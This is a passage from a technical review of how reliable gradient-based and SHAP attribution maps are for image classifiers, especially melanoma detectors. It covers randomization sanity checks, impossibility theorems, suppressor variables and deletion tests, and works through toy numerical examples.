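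The tests used a large classifier of everyday photographs and small networks for digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were scrambled. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

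Integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input had mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from before and after randomization with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels from lowest to highest. The correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

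### Why the outline survives

Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a reference image, and this multiplier does not depend on the network. The made-up example below uses two lesion pixels and two skin pixels, with healthy skin as the reference.

| Pixel | Difference from reference | Gradient, trained network | Attribution, trained network | Gradient, scrambled network | Attribution, scrambled network |
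|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | −0.60 | −1.0 | +0.600 | +0.7 | −0.420 |
| Lesion 2 | −0.50 | −0.8 | +0.400 | −0.9 | +0.450 |
| Skin 1 | +0.02 | +0.5 | +0.010 | −0.6 | −0.012 |
| Skin 2 | −0.01 | −0.9 | +0.009 | +0.8 | −0.008 |

The lesion gets by far the largest values from both networks because it differs most from the reference. The two attribution columns have a rank correlation of 0.8 for absolute values and −0.4 for signed values. Over a whole photograph, with random gradients, the signed correlation would be close to zero.

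Adebayo and colleagues made the same point by multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers. The image's structure dominated both products, especially when most of its pixels were zero. The difference between a lesion photograph and healthy skin is also mostly close to zero, although the photograph itself is not.

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a handwritten 3 remained visible in the product of gradient and input even after the network had trained on random labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that attributions multiplied by the input kept the structure of the image after the labels were shuffled, while those without the multiplication looked random. It also found that DeepLIFT SHAP, a close relative of the gradient explainer, changes when the model's weights are scrambled.

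Expected gradients also multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and each reference, so with a healthy-skin background the map favours the lesion even when the network's weights are random. Using other lesions as the background should weaken the lesion's outline in the map, because the differences then vary from one reference to the next, but is unlikely to remove it.

The sign, which the SHAP image plot shows as red or blue, is therefore the part of such a map that depends most on the learned weights. Sravani and Koppu's printed formula takes absolute values, which discards the sign. A reader who looks at where the colour lies but not at whether it is red or blue also misses the sign.

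### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a worthless map can easily pass a test that randomizes a model's weights and checks whether the map changes. Researchers often compare the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with no common structure. SSIM includes a term for how strongly the two maps vary together. Random noise does not vary together with anything, so a method that produced only noise would score close to 0, the best possible result on this test. The test therefore cannot distinguish a map that changed because the weights changed from one that is simply noisy. Guided backpropagation does badly on the test, yet it clearly beat plain and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the images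 and measured the effect on the prediction.

Binder and colleagues also pointed out that scrambling a network's weights from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for a while. Let the network compute $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is the output of the intact layers and $g$ is the scrambled rest. If $\phi$ does not react to some feature of the image, the whole network cannot react to it either, whatever weights $g$ has. A correct map therefore gives that feature a value near zero both before and after scrambling. In their example, a lake surface and a patch of grass stayed irrelevant for this reason. They also scrambled one layer of a network with shortcut connections, which carry signals around a layer. The scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so the map should have stayed similar too.

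The results of sanity checks also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, and their maps marked the relevant object. When an image shows only a digit on a black background, a method has to place its values on the digit. Most skin-lesion photographs are more like this second case because they show one lesion in the middle.

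Binder and colleagues explicitly accept that an explanation of a network must depend on the network. They object mainly to using the randomization test to rank methods, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had presented it as a way to rule out methods for tasks such as debugging. Failing the test still counts against a method if the comparison kept the signs of the attributions and the scrambling changed the network's output. Passing means little until someone has also shown that the map is not mostly noise.

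Not every use of a map requires it to depend on what the model learned. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, published in January 2026, argues that a map should depend only on the image, not on the network. This makes sense for a tool that locates flaws in a scan, but not for explaining why a melanoma classifier gave a particular score.

A September 2026 study of cattle photographs, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, shows how to make the scrambling test easier to interpret. It measured the correlation between maps before and after scrambling and compared it with two reference points. The ceiling was the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained classifier heads, and the floor was the agreement with a map of a different image of the same class. If the correlation stays near the ceiling, the map does not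 respond to the model.

Two gradient explainer maps of the same lesion share its outline even if one comes from a random network, so comparing them also requires a reference that involves no network. The difference between the photograph and the average background image would work. If a trained network's map resembles this difference about as closely as a scrambled network's map does, the outline is not evidence of learning.

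### Thirty melanoma classifiers

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) applied such checks to melanoma classifiers. They took 5,403 nevi and 614 melanomas from HAM10000 and set aside 200 of each for testing. They added altered copies of the remaining melanomas to bring the total to 1,656 melanoma images, then drew 15 random subsets with 818 images of each class. Using these subsets and an automatic search over training settings, they trained 30 networks of the same basic design. The networks' area under the ROC curve averaged 0.85 and varied little.

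The networks did not all make the same mistakes, although at least 25 of the 30 misclassified the same 17 images. Three primary care physicians classified 4, 5 and 6 of those 17 correctly. All 30 networks labelled one nevus a melanoma. It had more than one type of pigment network, which can be a sign of melanoma.

Young and colleagues explained the predictions with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. They chose Grad-CAM partly because it had passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. They were wary of methods that act as edge detectors, because doctors look for signs of melanoma at the border, so a map that merely traces the border would seem to make clinical sense. They ran three checks:

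- **Same network, same image, two runs.** Grad-CAM gave identical maps (SSIM 1). Kernel SHAP, which samples patch patterns at random, averaged 0.92.
- **Scrambled weights.** The first scrambling step lowered the similarity by 23% for Grad-CAM and 17% for Kernel SHAP, and each later step by 2 to 7%. The maps therefore depended on the weights. But the study gives no floor, so it is hard to tell how much of the original map remained.
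- **Three networks with the same area under the curve.** The maps differed by about 20% in SSIM on average, for both methods.

In one example, a network correctly labelled a lesion a melanoma with 99.9% confidence, while another with the same area under the curve labelled it a nevus with 99.6% confidence. The second network's maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues conclude that equally accurate networks can make predictions in completely different ways.

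The study shows that equally accurate networks can have different maps, but this does not make the maps unreliable. The 30 networks were trained on different subsets with different settings and misclassified different images, so they may have used different evidence. In the example above, the sum rule required the Kernel SHAP maps to differ because the two networks gave the lesion opposite scores.

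The study cannot prove that the networks relied on different evidence either. That would require changing the image, for example by brightening the dark corners, and checking whether only one network's score changes. Part of the 20% difference for Kernel SHAP comes from its random sampling, since two runs on the same network already differed by 8%.

Kernel SHAP does not use gradients, so these results do not carry over to the gradient explainer.

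### Chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods, including integrated gradients, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained and tested networks on 10,675 X-rays to detect a collapsed lung and 14,863 to detect pneumonia. In the weight test, a method passed if scrambling all the network's weights made its map less similar to the original than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays were to each other.

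Integrated gradients failed on both datasets. The multiplication described above may explain this, because it gives the maps from a trained and a scrambled network the outlines of the same X-ray, making them more alike than maps of two different X-rays. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both datasets. Guided backpropagation had failed most clearly in 2018, so its pass here supports the argument that the result depends on the task and on the measure of similarity.

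Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, and from two networks of different designs. Integrated gradients scored below an SSIM of 0.5 in both comparisons on both datasets. The best method, XRAI, which builds regions out of integrated gradients, reached 0.64 for collapsed lungs and 0.84 for pneumonia between networks of the same design. Two U-Nets trained to outline the collapsed lung directly agreed with an SSIM of 0.98.

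The 0.5 mark is only the midpoint of the scale, and it is a strict threshold for speckled pixel maps. The U-Nets were all trained to match outlines drawn by experts, whereas nothing in training makes two classifiers use the same pixels. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not be the same for different networks. Their results are a reason not to use one network's map to locate disease, but they are weaker evidence about whether each map correctly describes its own network.

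### Tests from 2026

In *CAMEO*, the closest recent test in dermoscopy, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a classifier on HAM10000 to separate melanomas from all other lesions and computed Grad-CAM maps for 3,000 training images. They then added noise too faint to see, recomputed each map three times and measured the similarity. The mean SSIM was 0.758, ranging from 0.451 to 0.967, and 24.8% of the images fell below 0.7, their limit for a stable map.

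Grad-CAM gives the same map every time for the same image and network, so these differences must come from the change in the image. The similarity figures alone are not enough to support Attia and Mukherjee's conclusion that an unstable map tracks something other than the lesion. The noise may also have changed the melanoma score, in which case the map should change too.

Stable maps do not show that the network uses the lesion, either. The researchers' maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner of some images, so the researchers set the attributions in that corner of every image to zero. The gradient explainer may be more stable under such noise because it averages over many blended images, or less stable because its maps are finer, and only a direct test could settle which.

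Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested GradientShap, Captum's near-equivalent of the gradient explainer, using 873,710 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared twelve attribution methods on them. Because the data were electrocardiograms, the findings should be applied to photographs only with caution.

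| Comparison | Result (correlation between maps) |
|---|---|
| Same network, GradientShap and a noise-averaged version of integrated gradients | 0.96 |
| Same network, methods of different types | Low throughout |
| Same method, ten networks with different starting weights | 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods |
| Same method, trained and fully scrambled network | Close to zero for most methods |

The weight test used one network and signed correlations. The correlations fell to about zero for every method except plain gradients, their noise-averaged version and guided backpropagation, so integrated gradients and GradientShap passed. This fits the signed result of Adebayo and colleagues, although integrated gradients had done poorly when judged by eye in 2018 and failed on the X-rays.

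The moderate agreement between retrained networks is harder to dismiss than in the study by Young and colleagues, because all ten networks for a diagnosis had the same design and training data, and the average area under the curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The networks could still have relied on different, equally informative parts of the heartbeat. A claim based on one network's map about which parts of a signal or lesion matter for a diagnosis might not hold for another network.

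### Does a scattered map mean a poor model?

AbuAlkebash, Saleh and Ertunç (2026), in *Explainable depth-wise and channel-wise fusion models for multi-class skin lesion classification*, built six classifiers for HAM10000, FM1 to FM6, that combine the features of two or three networks in different ways, and compared their SHAP maps for the same lesions. For a melanoma, the FM5 and FM6 maps had red pixels along the irregular border and in areas of mixed colour, which the researchers interpret as reasoning like a dermatologist's. The FM3 and FM4 maps were scattered, and the researchers infer that these two models failed to learn the signs of melanoma and are unreliable even when their answers are correct.

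Their results table does not support this for FM3:

| Classifier | SHAP map of the melanoma, as they describe it | Overall accuracy | Share of melanomas detected | Melanoma F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM3 | Fragmented and noisy | 90.42% | 75% | 0.75 |
| FM4 | Fragmented and noisy | 87.53% | 59% | 0.67 |
| FM5 | On border and mixed colours | 90.27% | 72% | 0.74 |
| FM6 | On border and mixed colours | 90.57% | 71% | 0.74 |

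The F1 score combines the share of melanomas detected with the share of melanoma diagnoses that were right. FM3 has the best melanoma F1 score of the six classifiers, and its accuracy is only 0.15 percentage points below FM6's, a difference of three images out of 2,005. FM4 has both a scattered map and the worst results, but with one classifier of each kind, a map's appearance is not a dependable guide to accuracy.

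FM3 might still be accurate for bad reasons, and AbuAlkebash and colleagues could reply that this is what they mean by unreliable. To support that, they would have to show that the scatter reflects what FM3 uses to make its predictions, but the scatter has at least two other possible explanations.

One is the noisiness of gradients in deep networks. Many networks are built from units that are either on or off, and the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. In a deep network, switches are so frequent that, as Binder and colleagues note, the gradients resemble random noise, and some of this noise remains in integrated gradients. The score itself can be smooth all the same. Take a function of one input:

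$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, so the function is practically a straight line, but its gradient ranges from −9 to +11.

The other explanation is sampling error. For the image $x=1$ and the reference 0, the exact attribution of this function is 1.008. A single random draw of the gradient has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The gradient explainer averages 200 draws by default, which leaves a standard error of 0.5, about half the attribution. A map made of thousands of such pixels would look like random noise, even though the model is nearly linear. Cutting the error to 0.05 would take about 20,000 draws.

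The paper does not state which SHAP explainer or background set produced the maps, so it is unclear how much of the scatter comes from these choices. The explainer could matter a great deal. *A deep learning-based computational pipeline predicts developmental outcome in retinal organoids*, published in January 2026, compared eight attribution methods on three networks that classify images of lab-grown retinal tissue. Grad-CAM and its relatives produced localised spots, methods that cover parts of the image produced separate patches, and gradient methods produced broader, more diffuse patterns.

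If the scatter remains with a very large number of draws, it comes from the network, whose score reacts to fine differences between neighbouring pixels. This could be a weakness, for example if another camera produces different fine detail. It does not show that the network failed to learn border irregularity, since a network can react to both.

AbuAlkebash and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM and SHAP mostly highlighted the same areas when FM6 was right and often different areas when it was wrong. They suggest treating disagreement between the two as a sign of low confidence. This is worth testing, but they don't report how often the two disagreed. In the heart data, methods of different types correlated weakly even though the networks were highly accurate, so a useful warning would need a threshold based on the usual level of disagreement.

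### Separating draws, retraining and method

Two maps of the same lesion can differ because the explainer drew different random samples, the network was retrained, or the maps come from different methods. To isolate one cause, researchers have to hold the other two fixed.

| Cause of the difference | Keep the same | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Network, photograph, background files and number of draws | The explainer's random seed | Young and colleagues' two runs of Kernel SHAP |
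| Retraining | Network design, training images and settings, explainer and its background files | The random seed of the training | Arends and colleagues' ten networks per diagnosis |
| Method | Network, photograph, explained score and, where possible, the reference images | The attribution method | Arends and colleagues' twelve methods |

The check on random draws should come first, because sampling error makes the other two comparisons look worse than they are. *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data* followed this order for networks that classify tissue by gene activity, running each explainer five times on the same trained network before comparing networks. Most explainers from computer vision gave inconsistent results across the five runs.

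If the errors of two maps are independent, a standard formula from statistics estimates the damage:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{exact}}\,\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

Here $r_{\text{exact}}$ is the correlation that the maps of two networks would have without sampling error, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the correlations between repeated runs on each network. Suppose the exact maps correlate at 0.8 and repeated runs at 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.48, and a researcher might wrongly attribute all of the difference from a perfect correlation of 1 to retraining. Using four times as many draws raises the correlation between repeated runs to 0.86 and the observed correlation to 0.69.

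The effect of retraining matters more for some uses of the map than for others. A hospital that runs one fixed network needs to understand that network, regardless of how another would behave. A researcher who wants to say which features of melanoma are informative should repeat the analysis on several trained networks and report how much the region attributions vary.

Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that their maps are reliable. GradientShap and noise-averaged integrated gradients correlated at 0.96 in the heart data, but both multiply gradients by the difference from a reference. If that difference produced a misleading outline, both methods would show it.

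## Does a region's value predict what would happen if the region changed?

The sum rule covers replacing the whole photograph with the background images, so it doesn't guarantee what would happen if one region changed and the rest stayed the same. In the worked example, the ruler has a region attribution of +0.6 and the photograph has a melanoma logit of 0.5. Removing the ruler would not necessarily lower the logit to −0.1, which would reduce the melanoma probability from 0.62 to 0.48.

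### Equal credit, unequal consequences

Take a toy classifier with two inputs, where $x_1$ is 1 if the photograph shows a suspicious lesion and $x_2$ is 1 if it shows a ruler. The photograph is (1, 1) and the only reference image is (0, 0). Three quite different classifiers give the same attributions:

| Classifier | Score | Lesion's attribution | Ruler's attribution | Score of the photograph | Score without the ruler |
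|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | $x_1x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs either | $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds them | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the classifier that needs both regions, the gradient for the ruler is $x_1$, the value of the other region, which averages 0.5 on the line from the reference to the photograph. In the classifier that needs either region, the gradient is 1 until the score reaches its maximum at the midpoint and 0 after that, so it also averages 0.5. An attribution of 0.5 is therefore compatible with losing all of the score, half of it or none of it if the ruler is removed.

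Shapley values also don't reliably predict what would happen if a region changed. A feature's Shapley value averages what it adds to the prediction over every order in which the features could be added, but erasing a ruler from the complete photograph measures only what the ruler adds when all the other features are already present.

The classifier that needs only one of the two inputs is the most misleading. Erasing the ruler doesn't change its score, so someone may conclude that it ignores rulers, but it would give a harmless lesion the full score if a ruler were beside it.

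The inference from a region's value to the effect of changing that region does hold when the score is a sum $a(\text{ruler}) + b(\text{everything else})$. The ruler's value is then $a$ for this photograph minus the average of $a$ over the background images. This equals the average drop in the score from replacing the ruler with what those images show at the same place. Replacing it with smooth skin may change the score by a different amount, so even for such a score the value may not predict the result.

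People who develop Shapley-style methods accept much of this. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), which presents such a method, distinguishes estimating causal effects from attribution, which divides up one prediction's departure from a baseline. In its example, a joint effect of 11% is split between two features as 6.5% and 4.5%. If the effect requires both features, removing either one loses all 11%. Sarpong and Commey claim more for Shapley values computed by filling in features from a background. They say these values show what would happen if a feature were forced to its baseline value, and recommend them for debugging. That is true of each comparison in the Shapley average, but the average need not equal any of them.

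### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, no way of reading the map can guarantee an accurate picture of how the network behaves near the photograph. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete, meaning it obeys the sum rule, and linear, which roughly means that the explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. SHAP values and integrated gradients qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues average integrated gradients over a distribution of baselines, which is the definition of expected gradients. The theorems therefore apply to the quantity that the SHAP gradient explainer estimates, and drawing more samples doesn't remove the limitation.

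Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly brightening a pixel would raise the melanoma score. The user has some rule that turns attributions into an answer, such as "yes if the attribution is positive". Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the truth is no, both taken for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

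$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A test that answers "yes" at random with probability $q$, whatever the map looks like, has sensitivity $q$ and specificity $1-q$, which sum to 1. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that a test's sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1.

A single extra unit in the network is enough to show why. Let the pixel have a brightness of 0.8 in the photograph. Half of the reference images have 0.8 there and the other half have 0.4, and the pixel's attribution is +0.6. Now add the following term to the score, where $u$ is the pixel's brightness:

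$$g(u) = 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7-u)$$

The new term is zero for any brightness above 0.7, so the network gives the same output as before for the photograph and for small changes to it. At a brightness of 0.4 the term adds 2.4. For the new term, integrated gradients give the pixel $g(0.8)-g(0.4) = -2.4$ for half of the references and 0 for the other half, an average of −1.2. The pixel's attribution therefore drops from +0.6 to −0.6. No other pixel's attribution changes, because the new term depends only on this pixel.

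Such terms can give a pixel any attribution without changing how the network behaves near the photograph. So any given map can come from a network where the true answer is yes and from another where it is no. If the rule returns yes for that map with probability $q$, its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity is at most $1-q$.

The argument requires a class of networks rich enough to contain the altered ones, which is easy for neural networks. It also requires some reference images to differ from the photograph by more than the small change the user asks about. Background sets of other people's lesions meet this second condition, and sets of near-copies of the photograph, which would not, aren't used in practice.

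The altered network does score the references higher, so −0.6 is correct as a comparison with them. The error is using that value to predict how small changes to this photograph would affect the score.

The sign can also flip without any change to the network, as the dark pixel's did when a skin-coloured reference replaced the black one. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a person's Shapley value for one feature is −3 or +12, depending on how widely the feature varies in the population, but raising the feature would lower the score in both cases.

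### How much the theorems prove

These worst-case results show that any given rule fails for some network, but not whether trained melanoma classifiers are among the networks where it fails. Training penalises terms that worsen predictions on real photographs, and if a network's score is close to additive, its attributions will be a decent guide to the effect of removing a region.

The problem also arises in networks that weren't contrived to show it. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on images, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP that masks features did about as well as chance. Training also hardly constrains how the network behaves on blends of photographs, so it could easily contain the kind of term in the example.

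They advise defining the task and then querying the network directly. To learn whether brightening a patch raises the score, a user can brighten it by several small amounts and run the network each time to compare the scores. Each query takes one forward pass, far less computation than a map. The method works for the classifier $x_1x_2$, provided the user tries changing the lesion and the ruler both separately and together. The map can still suggest which regions to try first, since no one can test every possible change.

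*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) later widened the negative findings with impossibility results for plain gradients, SHAP, anchors (rule-based explanations), and counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that gets a different label. It assumes exact SHAP values, so again the SHAP result does not come from sampling error.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with rankings of correlated features, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Suppose two equally accurate networks rely on two nearly identical pixels, one mostly on the left and the other mostly on the right. A ranking that is faithful to each network must put the left pixel first for one and the right pixel first for the other. A stable ranking, meaning one that does not depend on which of the equally accurate networks was trained, must be the same for both. A ranking can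 be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unordered. The proof is four lines long and has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. The result gives a simple reason to expect some of the disagreement between retrained networks in the heart data. Region attributions should suffer less from this problem than single-pixel attributions, because credit that moves between neighbouring pixels stays inside the region.

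### Credit for cancelling noise

An attribution that correctly describes the network may still mislead about the disease. For example, the network may use a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical relation to the diagnosis but improves the prediction by helping to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives lighting as a possible suppressor in photographs.

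Take a lesion with brightness $L$ on skin with brightness $S$, and a classifier whose melanoma score is the contrast $S-L$. A stronger lamp brightens both by the same amount, so the difference cancels the lamp out. Let the lamp's strength have nothing to do with the diagnosis. The background photographs have $S = 0.7$ and $L = 0.4$ on average, and one lesion, darker than average, appears under three lamps:

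| Lamp | Skin brightness | Lesion brightness | Skin's attribution | Lesion's attribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dim | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.5 |

The lesion and its score are the same under both lamps, but the SHAP map colors the surrounding skin red under the bright lamp and blue under the dim one. A patient's skin tone has a similar effect if it darkens the lesion and its surroundings alike. With these reference images, the skin around a dark-skinned patient's lesion would be blue, although darker skin is not evidence here of whether the lesion is malignant.

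Repainting only the skin to 0.7 lowers the bright photograph's score by 0.1, as the attribution suggests, because this score is linear. Turning down the lamp also darkens the skin but leaves the score unchanged. A developer who sees the skin marked red and concludes that the network relies on irrelevant background might crop the photographs to the lesion, which would remove the classifier's correction for the light.

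Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked this out for a general two-feature problem. Feature $x_1$ contains the diagnosis, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. Feature $x_2$ contains only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. The best linear classifier then has the weights

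$$w_1 = \alpha,\qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, one of the settings they illustrate, the weights are 0.70 for $x_1$ and −0.71 for $x_2$. The weight on $x_2$ is slightly larger in magnitude, although $x_2$ carries no information about the diagnosis on its own. When missing features are filled in independently, the SHAP values are $0.70\,x_1$ and $-0.71\,x_2$, and expected gradients gives the same values if the average reference is zero. SHAP as originally defined uses the conditional average instead, and it also gives credit to $x_2$.

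The paper's printed formula for integrated gradients contains squares of the features. This can't be right for a linear score, where the attribution is the weight times the feature's difference from the reference. The conclusion still holds with the correct formula, because the attribution to $x_2$ is also non-zero whenever $x_2$ differs from the reference.

Some methods do give the suppressor zero. The activation pattern, for example, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's score, and for $x_2$ the two contributions to this covariance cancel exactly. This method needs data as well as the model. Haufe and colleagues' main point is that nobody can tell what a weight is for from the model alone, because the weights that cancel noise in one dataset would combine independent evidence in another.

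A defender of SHAP can answer that it explains the network, which does use the skin. Haufe and colleagues do not dispute that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. They object that people also want to use the maps, for example, to judge whether a network relies on cancerous tissue or to discover new signs of disease, and that these uses assume the highlighted feature is linked to the diagnosis. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) requires such a link before a feature can be called important.

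That definition is too strict for debugging, where any feature the network uses matters, whether or not it is related to the disease. It seems right for claims about melanoma. It is harder to say how often suppressors distort real maps. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear problem, and they expect that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. In dermoscopy, one could at least check whether the brightness of the surrounding skin differs between melanomas and nevi in the training set before interpreting how a map colours that skin.

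### A deciding feature with no credit

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, computer scientists who work on logic-based explanations, have made a more fundamental objection. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they showed that even exact Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features:

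| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A model scores inputs with two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The input to explain is (1, 1), and all four possible inputs are equally likely in the background. When $x_1$ is 1, the score is 1 regardless of $x_2$, yet the SHAP value is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

Feature $x_1$ gets a value of zero because its two effects average to zero. If it joins first, it raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, a change of +0.25. If it joins after $x_2$, it lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1, a change of −0.25. Feature $x_2$ adds 0.5 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second.

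The gradient explainer has the same problem. The smooth function $1.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1x_2 - 0.5$ has the same four scores at the corners, and its expected gradients, with the four corners as the background set, are also 0 and 0.25. If $x_1$ were a blue-white veil and $x_2$ a hair, the map would show the hair in red and leave the veil blank, even though erasing the hair would not change the score and erasing the veil would raise it by 0.5.

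*Null importance* (2026) states that, for Shapley values that model interventions on the features, a feature gets zero if changing it never affects the score, whatever the other features are. A feature that does affect the score can also get zero, because its contributions can cancel.

These critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A set guarantees the prediction if holding its features at their present values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would lose that guarantee. In the example, the only such set is $\{x_1\}$.

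In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang illustrate the problem with two decision trees that predict how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. Both predict one activity for every honours student. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the first tree gives SHAP values of 0 for honours, +0.08 for the city and −0.50 for science. The second gives +0.28, +0.03 and −0.22. The trees differ only in their predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, a group that doesn't include this student.

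They also checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two constant ones, and more than 99% had at least one of the problems on their list. The most extreme problem, in which every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant one gets credit, never occurred. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines a published decision tree that classifies patients by signs such as neck stiffness, vomiting and seizures. For 151 of the 768 possible patients, an irrelevant feature had a larger value than a relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues extend the counterexamples to continuous models.

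The best defence of SHAP values is that they explain why a prediction differs from the average. The first tree predicts 1.42 activities on average and 1 for this student, and the SHAP values for city, science and honours account for the difference of −0.42. Arts students outside the honours programme raise the average, so their predictions should count in explaining that difference. Marques-Silva and Huang trace the problem to the same calculation, which counts every subset of fixed features and uses the numerical values of the predictions. The two sides therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether people read a SHAP value as a share of a difference or as a measure of what decided the case. The critics are probably right that most people read it as a measure of what decided the case.

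Others have defended SHAP by pointing to its use in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", and want the main conclusions of studies that used SHAP reassessed. They still want to keep Shapley values, and *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) argues for doing so with a new definition of the payoff. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

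They compared their corrected scores with SHAP's by measuring how much the top five features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the highest ranks the most weight. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the average overlap on 20 images was 0.0. They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, though the average overlap was 0.84 on one small dataset and 0.70 on another. The digit test used SHAP's sampling explainer, not the gradient explainer.

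The new scores probably would not help with skin photographs. A small change spread over many pixels can flip a deep network's diagnosis, so a set of pixels that guarantees the diagnosis however the other pixels change might have to include almost the whole image. The tool avoids this problem by checking only a sample of inputs, so its guarantee covers only that sample.

### Removing pixels and watching the score

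The most common way to test a map against the network is to remove the regions it highlights. An occlusion test covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and runs the network after each step. *EvalAttAI* (2023) removes 5% of the pixels per step. If the map is good, the class probability should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels first to a blank or blurred image, so a larger area is better.

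The insertion and deletion tests are less independent than they seem. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels first produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting the least important pixels first, if both procedures use the same blank image and change one pixel at a time. Insertion therefore checks whether the low-ranked pixels are dispensable. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones, so a method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

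Neither test checks the number +0.6. They use only the order of the pixels, and multiplying a whole map by ten leaves the result unchanged. They also measure the classifier along with the map. For the three toy classifiers, all with exact attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, deleting the ruler and then the lesion gives these scores:

| Classifier | Photograph | Ruler deleted | Both deleted | Area under the curve |
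|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Adds them | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Needs either | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The maps are equally correct, but by deletion score one looks three times as good as another. So although deletion scores can rank several maps of one network, they can't show that one melanoma classifier's maps are more trustworthy than another's.

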